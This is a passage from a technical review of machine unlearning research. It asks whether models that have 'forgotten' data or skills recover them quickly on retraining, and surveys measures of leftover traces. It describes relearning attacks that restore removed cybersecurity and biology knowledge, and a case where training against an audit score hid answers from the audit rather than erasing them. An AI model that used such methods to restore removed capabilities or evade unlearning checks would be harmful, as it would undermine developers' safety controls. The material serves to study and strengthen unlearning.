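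The networks previously trained on German reached 70 percent accuracy in 14.3 percent fewer steps than the French-only controls and 12.8 percent fewer than the English–French ones. By these figures, training on English reduced the steps by only about 2 percent, so most of the advantage came from German itself. The networks previously trained on German still needed about 86 percent as many steps as the French-only controls, so recovery here was mostly new learning, with a small but real contribution from a trace of the earlier training.

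### Facts that nothing else implies

New learning can explain the recovery of anything a model could guess, deduce or recognize as typical. The recovery of atypical examples is harder to explain this way, and the recovery of arbitrary facts missing from the retraining data is harder still.

Some of the evidence from withheld facts fits this view better than it first appears. In Deeb and Roger's tests, models recovered the years of historical events well, but a model can narrow down a year from other things it knows, and the tests had no comparison model that had never learned those events. Models barely recovered random birthdays, which can't be inferred from other facts, after two of the three unlearning methods.

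But many birthdays did return after RMU. Yoon and colleagues also recovered the full names of invented authors by retraining a model on similar questions about other people, and those names couldn't have been inferred from general knowledge. Song and colleagues suggest that the course of retraining largely determines which withheld facts come back. Even so, retraining can't recover an answer that is absent from the new data and can't be inferred from information in the model.

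Retraining can also reveal a trace of arbitrary facts when the data does include them. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) compared facts a model had learned and lost with matched facts it had not learned. For a third group of facts, the model had learned a plausible wrong answer of the right kind. If practice with the question were enough to speed up relearning, this group should have had an advantage too.

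On the study's measure of savings, facts the model had once known scored an average of 0.170 higher than facts it had never learned, while those with wrong answers showed no advantage (−0.002). The wrong answers may have interfered slightly, so the gap between them and the once-known facts probably overstates the effect. The comparison with facts the model had never learned doesn't have this problem, and it suggests that the model kept something of the link between each question and its answer.

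## Whether an unlearned model recovers faster than one that never learned

If much of the removed material is still in the weights, an unlearned model should recover faster or more fully than a never-trained control. If recovery is mostly new learning, the two should recover about equally. Few relearning experiments include a control trained from random weights. Two of the cleanest experiments with such a control are from 2025, and a larger one appeared in November 2026.

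### Images that a classifier gets wrong unless it has seen them

Siddiqui and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 classifier on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images in each of its ten classes. Their forget set was 500 images, either all airplanes or a mixture from every class. They applied several unlearning methods to the classifier and trained a control on the retain set alone. Then they gave every model ten more passes through the retain set, adding 0, 10 or 100 of the forgotten images, and measured accuracy on forgotten images kept out of this retraining.

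The forget set contained atypical images, which a classifier often gets wrong unless it has trained on them. The researchers found these images using published consistency scores, which estimate how well an image's label can be predicted from the other images in the dataset.

The results were clearest for SCRUB, which pushes the model's outputs on the forget set away from the original model's outputs; Circuit Breakers, which does the same to the model's activations; and random relabeling, which trains the model on wrong labels. After unlearning, these models classified around 50 percent of the forgotten airplanes correctly, close to the control's score. Retraining on the retain set alone raised their accuracy to nearly 100 percent, while the control stayed at about 50 percent.

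The original model got essentially all of these images right, so the reuse share is about

(1.00 − 0.50) / (1.00 − 0.50) = 1.

Everything that training on these airplanes had added to the model's accuracy came back, even though the retraining data contained none of them.

Unlearning may cause general damage to a classifier that any further training would fix, but repairing that damage can't explain why the unlearned model did better than the control. The control had no such damage and still got only half of the airplanes right, so repair alone should bring an unlearned model to about 50 percent.

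A model could also do well on forgotten airplanes by labeling too many images as airplanes. The mixed forget set rules this out, because no single label fits images from all ten classes. On that set the control's accuracy stayed very low, and many of the unlearned models again reached nearly 100 percent.

Adding 100 forgotten airplanes to the retraining data improved the control slightly on the other airplanes, but adding 100 forgotten images from the mixed set didn't improve it at all on the rest of that set, since learning one odd image helps a network little with an unrelated one.

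Some methods removed more. One continues training on the retain set with weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. The table shows its results on the airplanes, with the reuse share calculated for a control accuracy of 50 percent.

| Passes of unlearning | Forget accuracy after unlearning | After retraining without forgotten images | Reuse share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94.5% | 99.3% | 0.99 |
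| 30 | 77.8% | 93.6% | 0.87 |
| 50 | 60.0% | 82.2% | 0.64 |
| 100 | 41.8% | 66.1% | 0.32 |

After 100 passes, the model was less accurate than the control on the forgotten airplanes, but retraining raised its accuracy well above the control's. The gradual fall in the reuse share looks more like progressive loss than a single block over an intact memory. But accuracy is an average over many images, so the model may have recovered some completely and others not at all.

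The gap was smaller on Imagenette, a set of higher-resolution photographs. After retraining on the retain set, the control scored 63.5 percent and the SCRUB model 93.4 percent, a reuse share of at least 0.82. But SCRUB had not unlearned these images well. Before retraining, its model already scored 85.7 percent, compared with 67.5 percent for the control.

Siddiqui and colleagues also retrained a SCRUB model on CIFAR-10's test images, which it had never trained on, and it recovered less than it did with the retain set. This fits Hinton and Plaut's finding that rehearsing some old material also improves the rest. If the model were learning the airplanes anew, familiar images should have no advantage over new ones. However, the test set is about a fifth as large as the retain set, so the same number of passes gives fewer training steps, which may account for some of the difference.

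### Why typical images show no gap

When the forget set contained typical airplanes, the gap disappeared. The control classified essentially all of them correctly before any relearning, because they look like the airplanes it had trained on. This puts the denominator of the reuse share, A(original) − A(control), close to zero and makes the measure uninformative. Randomly chosen images gave nearly the same result, since most images are typical.

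For most images, a correct answer after relearning is no evidence that a trace of the original training survived, which is a large concession to the new-learning view. The weights may still hold a trace, but accuracy can't reveal it. An atypical image works somewhat like an isotope label, because a model that trained on it is much more likely to get it right than one that didn't.

The label is imperfect, since the control still gets about half of the atypical airplanes right. The finding also covers only a small part of what the classifier learned. The airplane forget set was the least predictable tenth of one class, and the mixed set was 1 percent of the training data. A body of technical knowledge presumably contains some material that a capable model could work out from what it still knows and some that it could only have memorized, and the experiment is evidence about the second kind.

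### Two students with the same outputs

Before retraining, the SCRUB model and the control were hard to tell apart. A common privacy test uses a model's loss on an image to guess whether the image was in the training data. The guesses were right 51.6 percent of the time for the SCRUB model and 52.2 percent for the control, where chance is 50 percent. But accuracy and this simple test are coarse measures, and a more sensitive one might have found a difference.

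Lee and colleagues made the outputs match about as closely as training allows. For language, they used the model trained on English and Korean and the control trained only on English. For arithmetic, they used models with 300 million weights, including the control trained without multiplication and division.

They then trained two "students" to copy the control. Training minimized the KL divergence between each student's next-token probabilities and the control's, on text from both the forget set and the retain set. One student started from the original model's weights, so it already had the Korean or multiplication capability, and the other started from random weights. The loss fell nearly to zero for both students.

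Finally, the researchers trained the two students and the control on the forget set for 500 steps (about 8 million tokens of Korean or 2 million of arithmetic) at each of ten learning rates. They compared the best result each model had reached at each point in training. In both experiments, the student that started from the original model relearned much faster than the student that started from random weights, which relearned at almost the same speed as the control. This order held at every learning rate.

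The students had the same design, learned to copy the same teacher on the same kind of text, and ended with almost the same outputs, but they started from different weights. Something from the earlier training must therefore have survived in the first student's weights and sped up its relearning, though it barely showed in the student's behavior.

An unlearned model can recover faster than one that never learned, even when their outputs match, because many settings of the weights produce the same outputs and gradient descent usually stops at one near its starting point. Small weight changes can make a network that knows Korean match one that doesn't by cancelling the effect of its Korean knowledge, without dismantling the layers that process Korean. Faster recovery is consistent with many internal states, so it doesn't show whether the Korean knowledge was intact but blocked or partly destroyed.

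Both students processed Korean text while copying the control, so that exposure alone cannot explain why only one of them had a head start.

The result also suggests a limit on other unlearning methods that train on outputs, which try to make the model behave as if it had never seen the forget set. Here the model had a real control to copy and matched its outputs almost perfectly, but it still recovered faster than the control learned. There is no obvious reason why a method that only approximates the control's outputs would do better.

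One weakness is that the first student had more training overall. In the language experiment, it had processed two billion tokens before it began copying the control, while the other student had processed none. Some of its advantage could come from better general features rather than from its earlier training on Korean. A stronger comparison would add a student that started from a model trained on English and a third language. Plantinga and colleagues made this kind of comparison with speech networks and found that earlier training on a related language accounted for very little of the head start. Speech recognition is a different task, but their result makes it less likely that general experience explains all of the difference here.

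### Chess, molecules and web text

Marosi and Antal (2026) matched general ability much more closely in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*. Their main models predict the next move in a chess game, and the removed skill was responding legally to check. The controls were trained on the same games as the other models, but their training loss excluded every move made while in check. On all other positions, each control predicted moves almost exactly as well as the models it was compared with.

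The researchers removed the skill from fully trained models in four ways. They used gradient ascent, a method like RMU, and two lengths of further training that left replies to check out of the loss. Then they put those replies back into the loss and counted the tokens each model needed before it gave legal moves 60 percent of the probability. Unlearned models often started with a higher score than the control, so the researchers started counting the control's tokens only once it had reached the unlearned model's starting score.

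They ran similar tests on two other kinds of model. One writes molecules as strings of characters, and they removed its ability to close a ring of atoms with the right digit. The other was trained on web text, and they removed its ability to make verbs agree with their subjects, as in choosing "are" after "the dogs". The table shows their results as savings.

| Removed skill | Size of models (weights) | Control's tokens ÷ unlearned model's tokens | Savings |
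|---|---|---|---|
| Replying to check | 9.7 to 163 million | 5 to 20 | 0.80 to 0.95 |
| Closing rings in molecules | 9.7 and 24 million | 4 to 11 | 0.75 to 0.91 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 300 million | 0.8 to 2.7 | −0.25 to 0.63 |

The chess and molecule results clearly favor the view that unlearning leaves a trace. The web-text result is mixed, and the control was faster in at least one case. But there were only seven comparisons, and unlearning had not worked well. The unlearned models still assigned the correct verb form 61 to 74 percent of the probability, compared with about 50 percent for the controls. Because the count starts from equal scores, it excludes any head start already visible in the model's answers.

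The main finding from the image classifiers also held in the chess models. Before returning replies to check to the training data, Marosi and Antal briefly trained every model on the other moves. Within 12 steps, models that had unlearned by gradient ascent assigned 81 to 91 percent of their probability to legal replies, not counting moves that were illegal for other reasons. The controls' figure changed by less than three percentage points, so gradient ascent had apparently done little more than block the skill.

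These savings are far larger than the 14 percent that Plantinga and colleagues measured for German. Their networks lost German during long training on French, which may overwrite more than a short unlearning run does. Similarly, the classifiers that unlearned through weight decay recovered less after longer unlearning. The tasks differ too much for a firm conclusion, but savings appear to depend on how a network lost the skill as well as on whether it once had it.

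### How much the controls already knew

The same study contains some of the best evidence for the new-learning view. The most fully trained chess controls learned to reply to check with less than 1 percent of the tokens that a network starting from random weights needed. The figure was 3.1 to 7.5 percent when counting a short warm-up before the replies returned.

Much of this speed came from knowledge relevant to check in particular. To show this, the researchers created a rule of equal difficulty by scrambling the labels of the correct moves. Networks starting from random weights learned the real and scrambled rules about equally fast, but the controls needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens for the scrambled rule as for the real one. The controls had therefore already learned part of the real rule from the rest of chess.

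Other models had trained only on games without checks. At the first check of a new game, they ranked the player's move highest among the legal replies 65 to 68 percent of the time, while fully trained models did so 68 to 71 percent of the time. The models trained without checks had learned which replies were good, but they often didn't treat a reply to the check as mandatory.

General knowledge therefore reduced the training needed to learn this skill more than a hundredfold in the best-trained models, or at least thirteenfold if the warm-up is counted. Having learned the skill before reduced it by a further factor of 5 to 20. In the analogy, the larger reduction comes from a good supply of PRPP and raw materials, and salvage adds a smaller one.

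The first factor also grows as models improve. Marosi and Antal kept seven-billion-weight models from learning the capitals of countries, then restored that part of the training. Starting from the last checkpoint, the models reached the target with 1.8 percent of the usual tokens in one run and 1.1 percent in another. If this continues in larger models, a control may learn a missing skill so quickly that a head start of five times or more saves an attacker very little training. Relearning within a few dozen steps would then be even weaker evidence of a trace than it is now.

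### The cost of a true control

Siddiqui and colleagues could train a classifier in about three hours on one consumer graphics card, so a control took little compute. They still ran each experiment only once, on the grounds that the differences were large. Language models take much more compute to train. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, using eight high-end data-center processors for the largest. They chose medicine because they lacked the compute to train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities clearly.

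Marosi and Antal found that their filtered models were ten times as resistant to later fine-tuning as models treated with a leading unlearning method, which agrees with the controlled comparisons. They cite a similar figure from another team for a model with 6.9 billion weights. But they also report that fine-tuning restored their filtered models' medical ability with less than 0.2 percent as many tokens as the original training used.

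The seven-billion-weight models in the capitals experiment had trained on only about 3.4 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of what commercial models receive. The researchers didn't unlearn anything from models of that size, and they compared unlearned models with matched controls only up to 300 million weights.

Filtering can also leave the control with some exposure to the removed material. Two small chess models that had trained on 3 percent of the replies to check needed only a quarter as much training later as models that had trained on none. A text filter that misses a few percent of the relevant documents could have the same effect. The control would then learn too quickly, and the unlearned model's savings would look smaller than they are. The chess controls may have this problem too, because their input still included the replies to check as part of each game.

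A control model that never learned a set of invented facts is easy to train, but comparing it with an unlearned model still needs care. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* found that this control, the retrained model, recovered most slowly, but it plots each model's gain from its own score at the start of relearning. A model whose answers unlearning has reduced to nonsense has more to gain than a retrained model that still writes sensible sentences, so its score can rise faster even if it remembers nothing about the invented authors.

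## Whether the remaining traces can be found and measured

If retraining reuses something that unlearning left behind, it must be in the model before retraining starts. A biochemist can measure how much hypoxanthine a cell contains without waiting for the cell to salvage it. Researchers have tried to measure these traces in neural networks by computing scores from an unlearned model's weights or internal activity. They then retrain the model and check whether the scores predicted how fully or how fast the answers returned.

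### How far the weights moved

The simplest score is the straight-line distance between the original weights θ₀ and the unlearned weights θᵤ:

‖θᵤ − θ₀‖ = √(sum of the squared changes in all the weights).

Siddiqui and colleagues measured how far unlearning had moved the weights of the classifiers they had compared with a retrained control. SCRUB, Circuit Breakers and random relabeling had moved the weights only a little, and the forgotten images came back almost completely. Training with weight decay had moved the weights farther and resisted recovery better. This makes sense, because gradient descent takes small steps and can reach the old solution more easily from nearby.

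To test the idea, they designed methods that deliberately move the weights. One adds random noise to every weight and then trains on the retain set, and another adds a term to the loss that rewards distance from the original weights. The resulting models were the farthest from the original and much harder to restore. But they were also less accurate on test images, and the most resistant methods were generally the least accurate.

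They also tried a measure based on the path between two models, mixing the models' weights in different proportions and testing each mixture. Accuracy collapsed partway between the original model and the retrained control but stayed high between the original and the SCRUB model, which suggests that SCRUB had never left the region around the old solution. However, a method they built to create such a collapse left the weights fairly close to the original, and it resisted relearning less well than the methods that increased distance. They concluded that distance was the more reliable measure.

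### Which weights moved

Distance counts changes to all weights equally, so it can be large in a model that has forgotten almost nothing. *Distance Is Not Enough* reports the effect of adding random noise to a language model with 14 billion weights. The noise moved the model a distance of 404, nearly as far as a deliberate unlearning method did (443). But accuracy on cybersecurity questions fell only from 58.3 to 56.2 percent, and further training on retained data didn't raise it. The noisy model looks robust by both its distance and its lack of recovery, although it had very little to recover. The noisy classifiers that Siddiqui and colleagues made were different because they were trained for a long time on the retain set after the noise was added, and could have lost the forgotten images during that training.

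The paper proposes a score called the Forget–Retain Alignment Gap, or FRAG, which depends on where the changes fall. Let W_ij be an original weight that connects input j of a layer to its output i, and let x_j be the typical size of input j on a set of examples. Two quantities describe how much more the weight matters for one set than for the other:

F_ij = |W_ij| · x_j(forget) / x_j(retain)

R_ij = |W_ij| · x_j(retain) / x_j(forget)

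A tiny constant in each denominator prevents division by zero. If D_ij is the squared change that unlearning made to the weight, then

FRAG = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D),

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two patterns have the same proportions and 0 when they don't overlap. A high score means that unlearning mostly changed weights that matter for the forget set and spared those that matter for the rest.

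Recovery should be slower if unlearning changed weights whose inputs are zero on every retained example. The gradient for W_ij is the value of input j multiplied by an error signal at output i, so if input j is zero, the gradient is zero too, and training on those examples can't undo the change. This argument is approximate, since training also alters the earlier layers that supply the inputs. It is weaker still if the retraining data include the forget set, because that text activates the inputs again.

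The researchers nonetheless tested FRAG by retraining 30 unlearned models from the TOFU benchmark on both sets together. They measured how much this raised extraction strength, which is high when a model can complete an answer word for word after seeing little of it. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1, was −0.78 between FRAG and this rise, so models with higher FRAG scores tended to recover less. For distance, it was −0.36. Some of the models came from a pruning method the researchers had designed on the same principle as FRAG, which could have strengthened FRAG's correlation. Without those models, the correlations were −0.74 for FRAG and −0.10 for distance.

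FRAG did well in the test where the argument about inactive inputs is weakest, so something else may explain part of its success. It may mainly distinguish pruning, which sets selected weights to zero, from fine-tuning, which changes nearly all of them slightly. In the smaller of the two TOFU models, the average scores, multiplied by 100, are between 0.000 and 0.004 for the four fine-tuning methods and about 0.4 and 3 for the two pruning methods. The score is not much use for comparing the fine-tuning methods with each other. RMU has the highest score of the four in both model sizes, yet its answers returned the most. The paper acknowledges that FRAG ranks such methods only coarsely.

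Computing FRAG for a model with a billion weights takes 25 seconds, while the shortest retraining test takes about half an hour.

### Strong and weak directions

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, apply a similar idea to activations. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on the forget set and applied principal component analysis to its activations. A few dominant directions account for nearly all the variation, followed by a long tail of minor ones. Let h₀, hᵤ and hᵣ be the activations before unlearning, after unlearning and after relearning. For a direction v_k, they calculate

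change share = |(hᵤ − h₀) · v_k| / Σ_j |(hᵤ − h₀) · v_j|

recovery ratio = ((hᵤ − hᵣ) · v_k) / ((hᵤ − h₀) · v_k).

The first is the share of the total change that falls along v_k. The second is 1 if relearning reverses the change completely and 0 if it reverses none of it. After gradient ascent, most of the change was along the dominant directions, where relearning often reversed more than 90 percent of it. Relearning reversed much less of the change along the minor directions.

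They explain the difference with a simplified model of training, in which the network responds to small weight changes along a straight line. If σ_k² is the variance of the activations along v_k, then after T steps of relearning

recovery ratio ≈ 1 − exp(−c · σ_k² · T),

where c is a constant. Suppose that c·σ_k²·T has reached 3 for a dominant direction. Relearning has then reversed 95 percent of the change. For a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the exponent is 0.03 and relearning has reversed only 3 percent. As with FRAG, training restores what its examples strongly activate, and changes elsewhere last longer. The formula also requires the retraining data to share its dominant directions with the forget set.

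According to Xiao and colleagues, the dominant directions carry what many texts have in common, and the minor ones carry what is specific to each. On this account, ordinary unlearning disrupts the shared structure but leaves the specific information largely unchanged, so many answers return together when relearning repairs that structure. This would fit the result of Yoon and colleagues' experiment, in which the names of fictional authors reappeared once the model could produce the stock phrase before them.

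However, the evidence that minor directions stay intact is weaker than it looks. The change share measures absolute change, and activations vary little along a minor direction. Under the paper's theorem, the squared change grows in proportion to the variance. If a direction with a typical spread of 10 moves by 5, a direction with a spread of 1 would move by about 0.5. Each moves by half its typical spread, but the second contributes far less to the total change. Unlearning might therefore damage the specific information about as badly as the shared structure.

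An experiment that changed the loss supports the practical claim more directly. Xiao and colleagues removed the dominant directions from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss, so that training had to act on the minor ones. For comparison, they removed the same number of middle-ranking or random directions instead. For all the models, they also used an existing technique that filters common directions out of the gradients. They then retrained each model on 80 percent of the forgotten questions and tested it on the rest, as Deeb and Roger had done.

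| Directions removed from the loss | Cybersecurity, unlearned → relearned | Biology, unlearned → relearned |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% |
| Middle-ranking | 19.6% → 36.9% | 22.5% → 29.3% |
| Random | 19.9% → 37.6% | 21.6% → 29.7% |

Removing the dominant directions left the least to recover. The size of the rise exaggerates the benefit, though, because the questions have four choices. The cybersecurity models that began below 20 percent were doing worse than guessing, so part of their gain is a return to 25 percent. The final scores differ by only five or six points. Much of the resistance came from the older gradient technique, which by itself cut the relearned cybersecurity score from 55.8 to 37.2 percent. When the researchers applied the new loss to RMU without that technique, the relearned score fell only from 54.6 to 53.9 percent.

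### Reading an answer that the model doesn't give

A high FRAG score means that training will find it hard to undo what unlearning did, but the score doesn't show whether any particular answer is still in the model. Song and colleagues tried to read the answers themselves. Their measure, J-Access, uses questions that point to a forgotten author without naming the person, and counts only those where the model fails to produce the name. For each of these questions:

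1. Record the activations h at several middle and late layers.
2. Multiply h by a matrix J, which estimates how a change at that layer would alter the activations near the output. J is an average of derivatives over ordinary text.
3. Convert the result into a score for every token, using the model's own output layer.
4. Count the name as accessible if any part of it is among the ten highest-scoring tokens at any of the layers and positions examined.

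Some names will pass this test by chance, so Song and colleagues run the same questions through the original model and through a control trained without the authors. If A is the fraction of names that are accessible, the score is

J-Access = (A(unlearned) − A(control)) / (A(original) − A(control)).

A score of 1 means that the names are as accessible as they were before unlearning, and a score of 0 means that they are no more accessible than in a model that never saw them. The score has the same form as the reuse share, but researchers can calculate it before any retraining.

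One audit covered 398 publicly released models that had unlearned some of TOFU's fictional authors by one of eight methods. In 85 percent, the names were more accessible than in the control, and for 73 percent the difference was statistically significant. The median score was 0.69, but methods differed widely. NPO had a median of 0.00, with fewer than half of its models above the control. Of the two methods that train a model to answer "I don't know", IdkNLL had a median of 1.00, with every model above the control, and IdkDPO had a median of 0.59, with 87 percent above it. Models unlearned by the same method also varied a great deal, so a result for one NPO model is weak evidence about another trained with different settings.

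Song and colleagues then retrained the control and a selection of the models on some forgotten authors and tested them on others. J-Access had a correlation of −0.70 with the number of steps to recovery, so models with more accessible names tended to recover faster. Its correlation with the number of answers recovered beyond the control's gains was weaker, at 0.35. A version that looked for other words in the answers as well as names reached 0.71 when models were compared within each method.

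Among models that had passed the usual test of forgetting, the correlation with the number of answers that returned was only 0.18. A forecast would be most useful for these models, because a developer is unlikely to release one that still gives the unwanted answers.

J-Access was close to useless for predicting which individual facts would return. Given one fact that returned and one that didn't, it ranked the returned fact higher 50 to 56 percent of the time, depending on the version, where chance is 50 percent. The probability the model assigned to the right answer before retraining did slightly better, at 58 percent.

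Detecting a trace perfectly may not help with forecasting either. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, to detect memorization. The probe scored a perfect 1.000 on the edited model throughout, which is consistent with the deleted secret's quick return. But a probe that always gives its maximum score cannot rank models by how much remains.

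### Moving activations from one model to another

Researchers can also look for traces with activation patching, which means recording activations in one model and copying them into another as it processes text. If the copied activations make the second model produce the answer, they presumably encoded it. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) uses this technique to compute an Unlearning Depth Score, which is higher when removal is more thorough. The score covers only the specific part of each answer, such as a name, because a model can predict the stock phrases around it without having learned the fact.

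Song and colleagues found a correlation of −0.72 between J-Access and this score, meaning that models whose names were more accessible tended to have shallower removal. The two methods work differently, so their agreement makes it less likely that J-Access merely reflects a quirk of its matrix.

Patching results are hard to interpret when the receiving model already knows the fact, because its later layers might fill in the answer even if the copied activations don't contain it. *TULIP* (2026) points out that in much earlier work the receiving model did know the fact, or the researchers hadn't controlled for this. *TULIP* instead uses a receiving model that never learned the fact, and found that beyond a certain layer, this model turned the copied activations into the right answer as well as a model that had learned it.

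The final step, putting an answer into words, therefore relies on general knowledge that a control also has. In the comparison with cells, this step corresponds to PRPP, not to a leftover base. The control lacks the earlier step that forms the answer. The layer where the model moves from forming the answer to putting it into words also varies widely between inputs. J-Access searches the same band of layers for every question, which might be one reason it can't identify which facts will return.

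### Training against the measure

If accessible names are associated with faster recovery, developers might try to prevent recovery by training a model to lower its J-Access score. Song and colleagues added an accessibility penalty to the unlearning loss and ran each setting with three random seeds. The table compares their results with those for models that were deeply or shallowly unlearned according to the depth score.

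| Model | J-Access | Depth score | Answers that returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.67 | 0.75 | 28.3% |
| Penalty of 5 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 34.7% |
| Penalty of 10 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 38.7% |
| Gradient difference, deep | 0.09 | 0.97 | 2.5% |
| Gradient difference, shallow | 0.62 | 0.34 | 80.0% |
| RMU, deep | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.0% |
| RMU, shallow | 0.59 | 0.17 | 69.5% |

The penalty made the names less accessible, but more answers came back after retraining, and the depth score hardly changed. Song and colleagues conclude that the training hid the names from the audit instead of removing them. That is a reasonable reading, but the penalty also lowered the models' general usefulness from 0.53 to 0.47, and this damage may have affected recovery. Evidently, a score that predicts recovery in models trained without it can stop predicting recovery once training targets the score.

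J-Access also misses a large difference in recovery even without a penalty. In the table, the model trained with no penalty and the shallow gradient-difference model have similar J-Access scores, 0.67 and 0.62, but 28 percent of the answers returned in the first and 80 percent in the second. The depth score clearly separates the two models.

### Equal outputs, different features

The measures so far look for something that remains from the original model. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, compare the unlearned model with the retrained control instead. Their classifiers have a feature extractor and a head, like those in Dehghani and colleagues' study, and φ(x) is the extractor's output for an image x. For any two images, let

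K_ij = φ(x_i) · φ(x_j),

which is large when the network represents the images alike.

Suppose that the control and the unlearned model give identical outputs on N images, and that we update each head once on image i, leaving the extractor alone. Let g_i be the gradient of the loss with respect to the output on that image, which must not be zero, and η the size of the step. The step changes the output on any other image j by −η·g_i·K_ij. The outputs were equal beforehand, so afterwards they differ by

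−η · g_i · (K_ij(control) − K_ij(unlearned)).

Dolgova and colleagues square these differences and add them up over every pair of images, starting again from the original heads for each i. If F_i is the table of a model's outputs on all N images after the update on image i, the result is

Σ_i ‖F_i(control) − F_i(unlearned)‖² / (η² · ‖g_i‖²) = ‖K(control) − K(unlearned)‖².

Two models can produce all the same outputs and still produce different ones after a single step of training. The total difference, adjusted for the size of the steps, equals the mismatch in how the models relate images to one another.

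As an invented example, suppose two photographs of horses have a similarity of 0.2 in the control and 0.9 in a model that has unlearned horses. A training step on the first photograph that raises the horse score by 0.1 for each unit of similarity will raise the second photograph's score by 0.02 in the control and 0.09 in the unlearned model. Teaching the unlearned model to recognize one horse therefore largely teaches it to recognize the others. This is one possible reason that Lee and colleagues' two students relearned at different speeds despite having matching outputs, although those students updated all their layers.

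If we swap the two similarities, the mismatch stays the same but the control learns faster. The equation therefore predicts that the models will diverge, but not which will learn faster.

Measuring the mismatch in real networks is complicated, because two controls trained from different random seeds also differ from each other. Dolgova and colleagues therefore compare groups of 20 models. They find the main patterns in how each control responds to a set of images, and group similar patterns from different controls into features. A feature t has a strength w_t. If ρ_t is its highest correlation with any main pattern in the unlearned models, and γ is the correlation that counts as a full match, the penalty for that feature is

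d_t = √(1 − min(1, ρ_t/γ)²),

and the feature discrepancy is

√(Σ w_t² · d_t²) / √(Σ w_t²).

The figure is 0 if the unlearned models have a counterpart for every feature of the controls, and 1 if they have none. Swapping the groups gives a second figure, for features that the unlearned models have and the controls lack.

In the main experiment, Dolgova and colleagues made classifiers unlearn 20 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, using one of eight methods for each classifier. They then froze each extractor and trained a new head on the retain set and half of the forget set. Among most of the methods, those with a larger discrepancy on the forgotten images, counting both missing and extra features, also had a larger accuracy gap between the unlearned models and the controls after this relearning.

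Results for Representation Unlearning, a method that targets activations, show how little the usual tests reveal. Its models got 2.8 percent of the forgotten images and 70.6 percent of the test images right, compared with zero and 70.8 percent for the controls. By these two measures, it came closest to retraining of the eight methods. But on the forgotten images, it had the largest feature discrepancy and one of the largest gaps after relearning.

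Some unlearned models, however, recovered more than the controls and others less, so a high discrepancy can reflect damage from unlearning as well as a remaining trace. When the researchers trained new heads to identify flowers, models unlearned with random labels reached 75.5 percent and the controls 90.3 percent, because unlearning had removed features that the controls kept. The discrepancy can also include features that the original model never had, since retraining without the forget set may produce new ones. The controls are imperfect too, because like the birds control in Jang and colleagues' study, they started from a network pretrained on ImageNet-21K and had probably seen many of the removed classes.

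To test whether the mismatch affected relearning, Dolgova and colleagues edited the features. In models unlearned by a method called SalUn, they removed features that the controls lacked and added those that the controls had, which brought relearning closer to the controls' results. Adding random features instead of the controls' features helped less, and in models unlearned by another method, AMUN, it widened the gap. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the features themselves.

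*Erased, but Not Gone* found that some models with mismatched features relearned faster than retrained controls. Given five forgotten images, classifiers treated with either of two methods, SSD and POUR-D, reached 90 percent accuracy on the forgotten class sooner and still recognized the other classes. Models treated with another method did not recover in the time allowed.

### One trace or several

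Salvage in a cell depends on several things that biochemists measure separately. A cell with plenty of hypoxanthine can't salvage it without both HGPRT and PRPP. The measures of unlearned models also seem to capture different things.

J-Access and the depth score both estimate how much of an answer is still in the model, and they largely agree until training targets one of them. FRAG and the analysis of minor directions concern how easily training can undo the changes that unlearning made. The two are closely related, because both follow from the fact that gradients are larger where activity is stronger. A model could score well on one kind of measure and badly on the other, for instance if unlearning changed only weights that the retained text never activates but left most of the answer elsewhere. Feature discrepancy is broader than either kind, because it counts any difference from the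 control, including damage.

Some apparent conflicts come from how researchers define recovery. Siddiqui and colleagues found that models whose weights changed more recovered less. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* reports nearly the opposite for the CoFi shift, a measure of structural change inside the model. Across 11 models, those with a larger shift on the target subject regained more accuracy (correlation 0.65). But *TRIAGE* defines recovery as accuracy gained after unlearning, and models that had hardly changed had lost little accuracy to regain. A measure can therefore predict this kind of recovery partly by detecting which models had forgotten anything.

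None of these studies applies all of the measures to the same models, so we don't know how far the measures overlap. Differences in how the models were unlearned could also explain why the measures correlate with recovery. A longer or more aggressive unlearning run might move the weights farther, make names less accessible and slow recovery, even if retraining used nothing that the measures detect. Song and colleagues partly allow for this by adjusting for how well each model had forgotten and how useful it remained, which lowers the correlation between J-Access and the number of returning answers only from 0.35 to 0.33. This makes it less likely that such differences explain the whole correlation, but two summary scores can't capture every difference between unlearning runs.

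## Whether removing the traces makes recovery as slow as first learning

If an unlearned model recovers a skill quickly because a trace remains in its weights, a model without the trace should learn the skill as slowly as a control that never learned it. Nobody can yet locate and remove the trace of a particular skill, so researchers have used cruder approaches. They copy a model's behavior into new weights, confine the unwanted knowledge to a part of the network that they can delete, or keep that knowledge out of the training data.

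Because damage can also slow relearning, the result to look for is a match with the control and not slowness alone.

### Copying behavior into fresh weights

Lee and colleagues trained their two students by distillation, which means training one model (the student) to copy the outputs of another (the teacher). In a second experiment, the teacher was an unlearned model and the student started with random weights. This student learned only from the teacher's outputs, so it should not have inherited any trace hidden in the teacher's weights.

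The teachers were the English–Korean and arithmetic models after unlearning by gradient difference, MaxEnt or RMU. The students had the same design and trained on unlabeled text from the original training data. Every student relearned the removed skill much more slowly than its teacher, and some relearned it about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data learned it. Teacher and student behaved alike before relearning, so the difference in speed must come mainly from their weights.

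RMU did less well on arithmetic. Its teacher got 62 percent of the addition and subtraction problems and 6.8 percent of the multiplication and division problems right, compared with 80 and 1.3 percent for the MaxEnt teacher. The RMU student resisted relearning better than its teacher did, but by a smaller margin than with the other methods. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the poorer teacher, which makes sense because a student can copy whatever part of the skill still shows in the teacher's outputs.

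### Keeping some of the old weights

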